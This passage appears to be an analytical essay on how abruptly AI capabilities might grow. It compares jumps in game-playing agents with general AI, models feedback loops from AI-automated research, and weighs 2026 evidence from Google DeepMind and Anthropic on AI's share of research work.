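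It is uncertain whether general AI has a prerequisite with similarly wide reach. Reliability over long tasks may be one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of tasks with 100 independent steps, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. That improvement would help with 100-step tasks in law, programming and accounting. But tasks differ in length, and at 99.9% per step the agent would still complete only 37% of tasks with 1,000 steps. Since longer tasks need higher reliability, the gains would arrive at different times as reliability improved, and overall performance would rise more smoothly.

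Some abilities are also worth far more than others, which counting them equally hides. Yudkowsky gives the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but has almost no economic value, because nobody can let it drive alone. The final 1% would then bring most of the value. AI Impacts replies to arguments of this kind that new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, because people can usually work alongside an incomplete system, less efficiently, and get some value from it earlier. Both can be right about different jobs, so the economic effect of AI could be gradual in one industry and sudden in another even if its abilities grew in the same way in both.

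### How games differ from general AI

Games give perfect feedback, and getting it takes very few resources. The rules are known, a finished game has a definite winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games. Straka and colleagues' faster simulator, for example, helped them make a large advance in Generals.io. Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system but points out that people had the same information and still needed centuries to learn the game. He concludes that human learning is slow even when no facts are missing.

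That is a good reply to the claim that AI must learn at a human pace, but AI still has to wait for results outside games. A chemist's experiment takes as long as the reaction does, however fast the chemist thinks. If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments take up the other 10%, unlimited thinking speed makes the project at most ten times as fast. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since proof checkers and software tests can check work quickly. Jumps like AlphaGo's are therefore more plausible there than in medicine or management.

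Little prior investment is another reason to expect jumps in games. Christiano says Go programs could improve so much because so few people had been working on them. Large companies now compete to build general AI, so an easy improvement is less likely to go unnoticed for long. In 2021 Yudkowsky countered with EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from very little play. He said the results, if true, falsified Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort.

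Critics of Christiano's explanation add that it depends on how one defines a field. AI research as a whole may be crowded while only a few people work on the method that turns out to matter. Someone could then explain away any jump afterwards by saying that the method had been neglected. Christiano's side replies that when many people care about a task, a neglected method seldom overtakes all the others suddenly. People can check this claim by counting how often neglected methods do so on tasks with large budgets. Go is a poor test because the teams working on it before AlphaGo were small.

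Games also have one objective, and what an agent learns may be useless elsewhere. After hundreds of millions of games, Baker and colleagues' agents were no better than beginners at building shelters in a new task. A jump in their ramp use would barely change any broad measure of ability. General models have many abilities, so a jump in one could matter less because averaging across them smooths it out. But one network and one training process produce all of these abilities, so a single improvement can help with many tasks at once, which could make jumps more important.

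Finally, unlike today's general models, most of these game agents started with no prior knowledge. The agents in *AgentGarten*, which began with general knowledge, used ramps within a handful of games instead of about 100 million. *AgentGarten* cautions that the two approaches differ too much for these figures to give a direct ratio of learning efficiency. Still, broad pretraining could remove many of the long waits for a chance discovery that came before jumps in games. It might also make jumps more frequent in calendar time, if a model that already knows a lot can master a new task within days.

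### AI research as a form of self-play

AI research may be the part of general AI most like AlphaZero. In AlphaZero's training, better networks produced better games, which were then used to train still better networks. AI systems that design, train and test their successors would form a similar loop. Feedback would also be fairly quick, because developers can measure a new model's performance as soon as they have trained it. Christiano has agreed that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast.

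AlphaZero's improvement slowed, however. One doubling of its training added less than half as many Elo points as the doubling before, though the training schedule may make the slowdown look larger than it was. A feedback loop can therefore run out of easy improvements even when each cycle helps the next. AI research also has an expense that AlphaZero's games did not, because testing an idea properly can mean training a large model.

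Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* weighs this feedback against diminishing returns. It compares the rate of improvement in AI software with the growth rate of the number of researchers, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. If so, progress could accelerate once AI did the research.

Suppose, as an invented example, that software efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of research effort by humans. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort going into the next one. In a simple model where twice the effort means twice the pace, each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 9.5, 7.5 and 6 months. If the ratio were 0.7 instead of 1.5, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last.

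Christiano has sketched a more extreme version, in which AI's output doubles once a year under human researchers, then in six months, three months and so on once AI takes over the research. All the doublings after the takeover would fit within one year. He thought this unlikely but coherent. There is no discontinuity, because each doubling is only somewhat faster than the one before, but people would have almost no time to respond. Yudkowsky thinks the step from below human ability to far above it could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano considers two years likely and rules out two hours, so the two could agree that takeoff would take two years but disagree about whether there would be any warning.

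Experts still disagree about whether such a loop is close, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop. Some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with rapid acceleration. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Broad measures of progress in 2026

The most direct evidence that jumps average out comes from measures covering many abilities at once. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an internal index of AI capability that had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

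Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment. A model can be above the trend for its date and still perform as expected for the computation behind it, as Zheng and colleagues' largest Craftax run did. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, but a yearly gain that large could have come from one exceptional release or from many small improvements.

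A steady index suggests that, so far, no single change has greatly lifted most abilities at once, but it is weaker evidence about the future. In the version of the invented 100-ability example with a shared prerequisite, the total rises by exactly ten for each tenfold increase in computation until 45 abilities appear together, so a forecaster with perfect data up to that point would have seen a straight line.

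Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in November, when he told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the latest models' quality and faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had launched four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. The two accounts may be compatible, since most of those launches came after the October report, and a company can release several versions with different trade-offs between speed and depth without its best model improving any faster.

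Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and any measure that starts near zero can multiply quickly. Even at face value, 26% need not mean much faster progress. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and researchers divide their time among the rest, the work speeds up by a factor of

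$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A speed-up of 1.35 could be hard to notice in an index that varies from model to model. But if the share kept rising steadily, most of the acceleration would come near the end, and the step from 90% to 99% would add far more speed than everything before it. Progress could then change pace abruptly without any jump in what AI can do. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it could understate or overstate the speed-up. AI might run many useful experiments that people would never have had time for, or a shortage of computing power might hold up research even after AI had taken over all the thinking.
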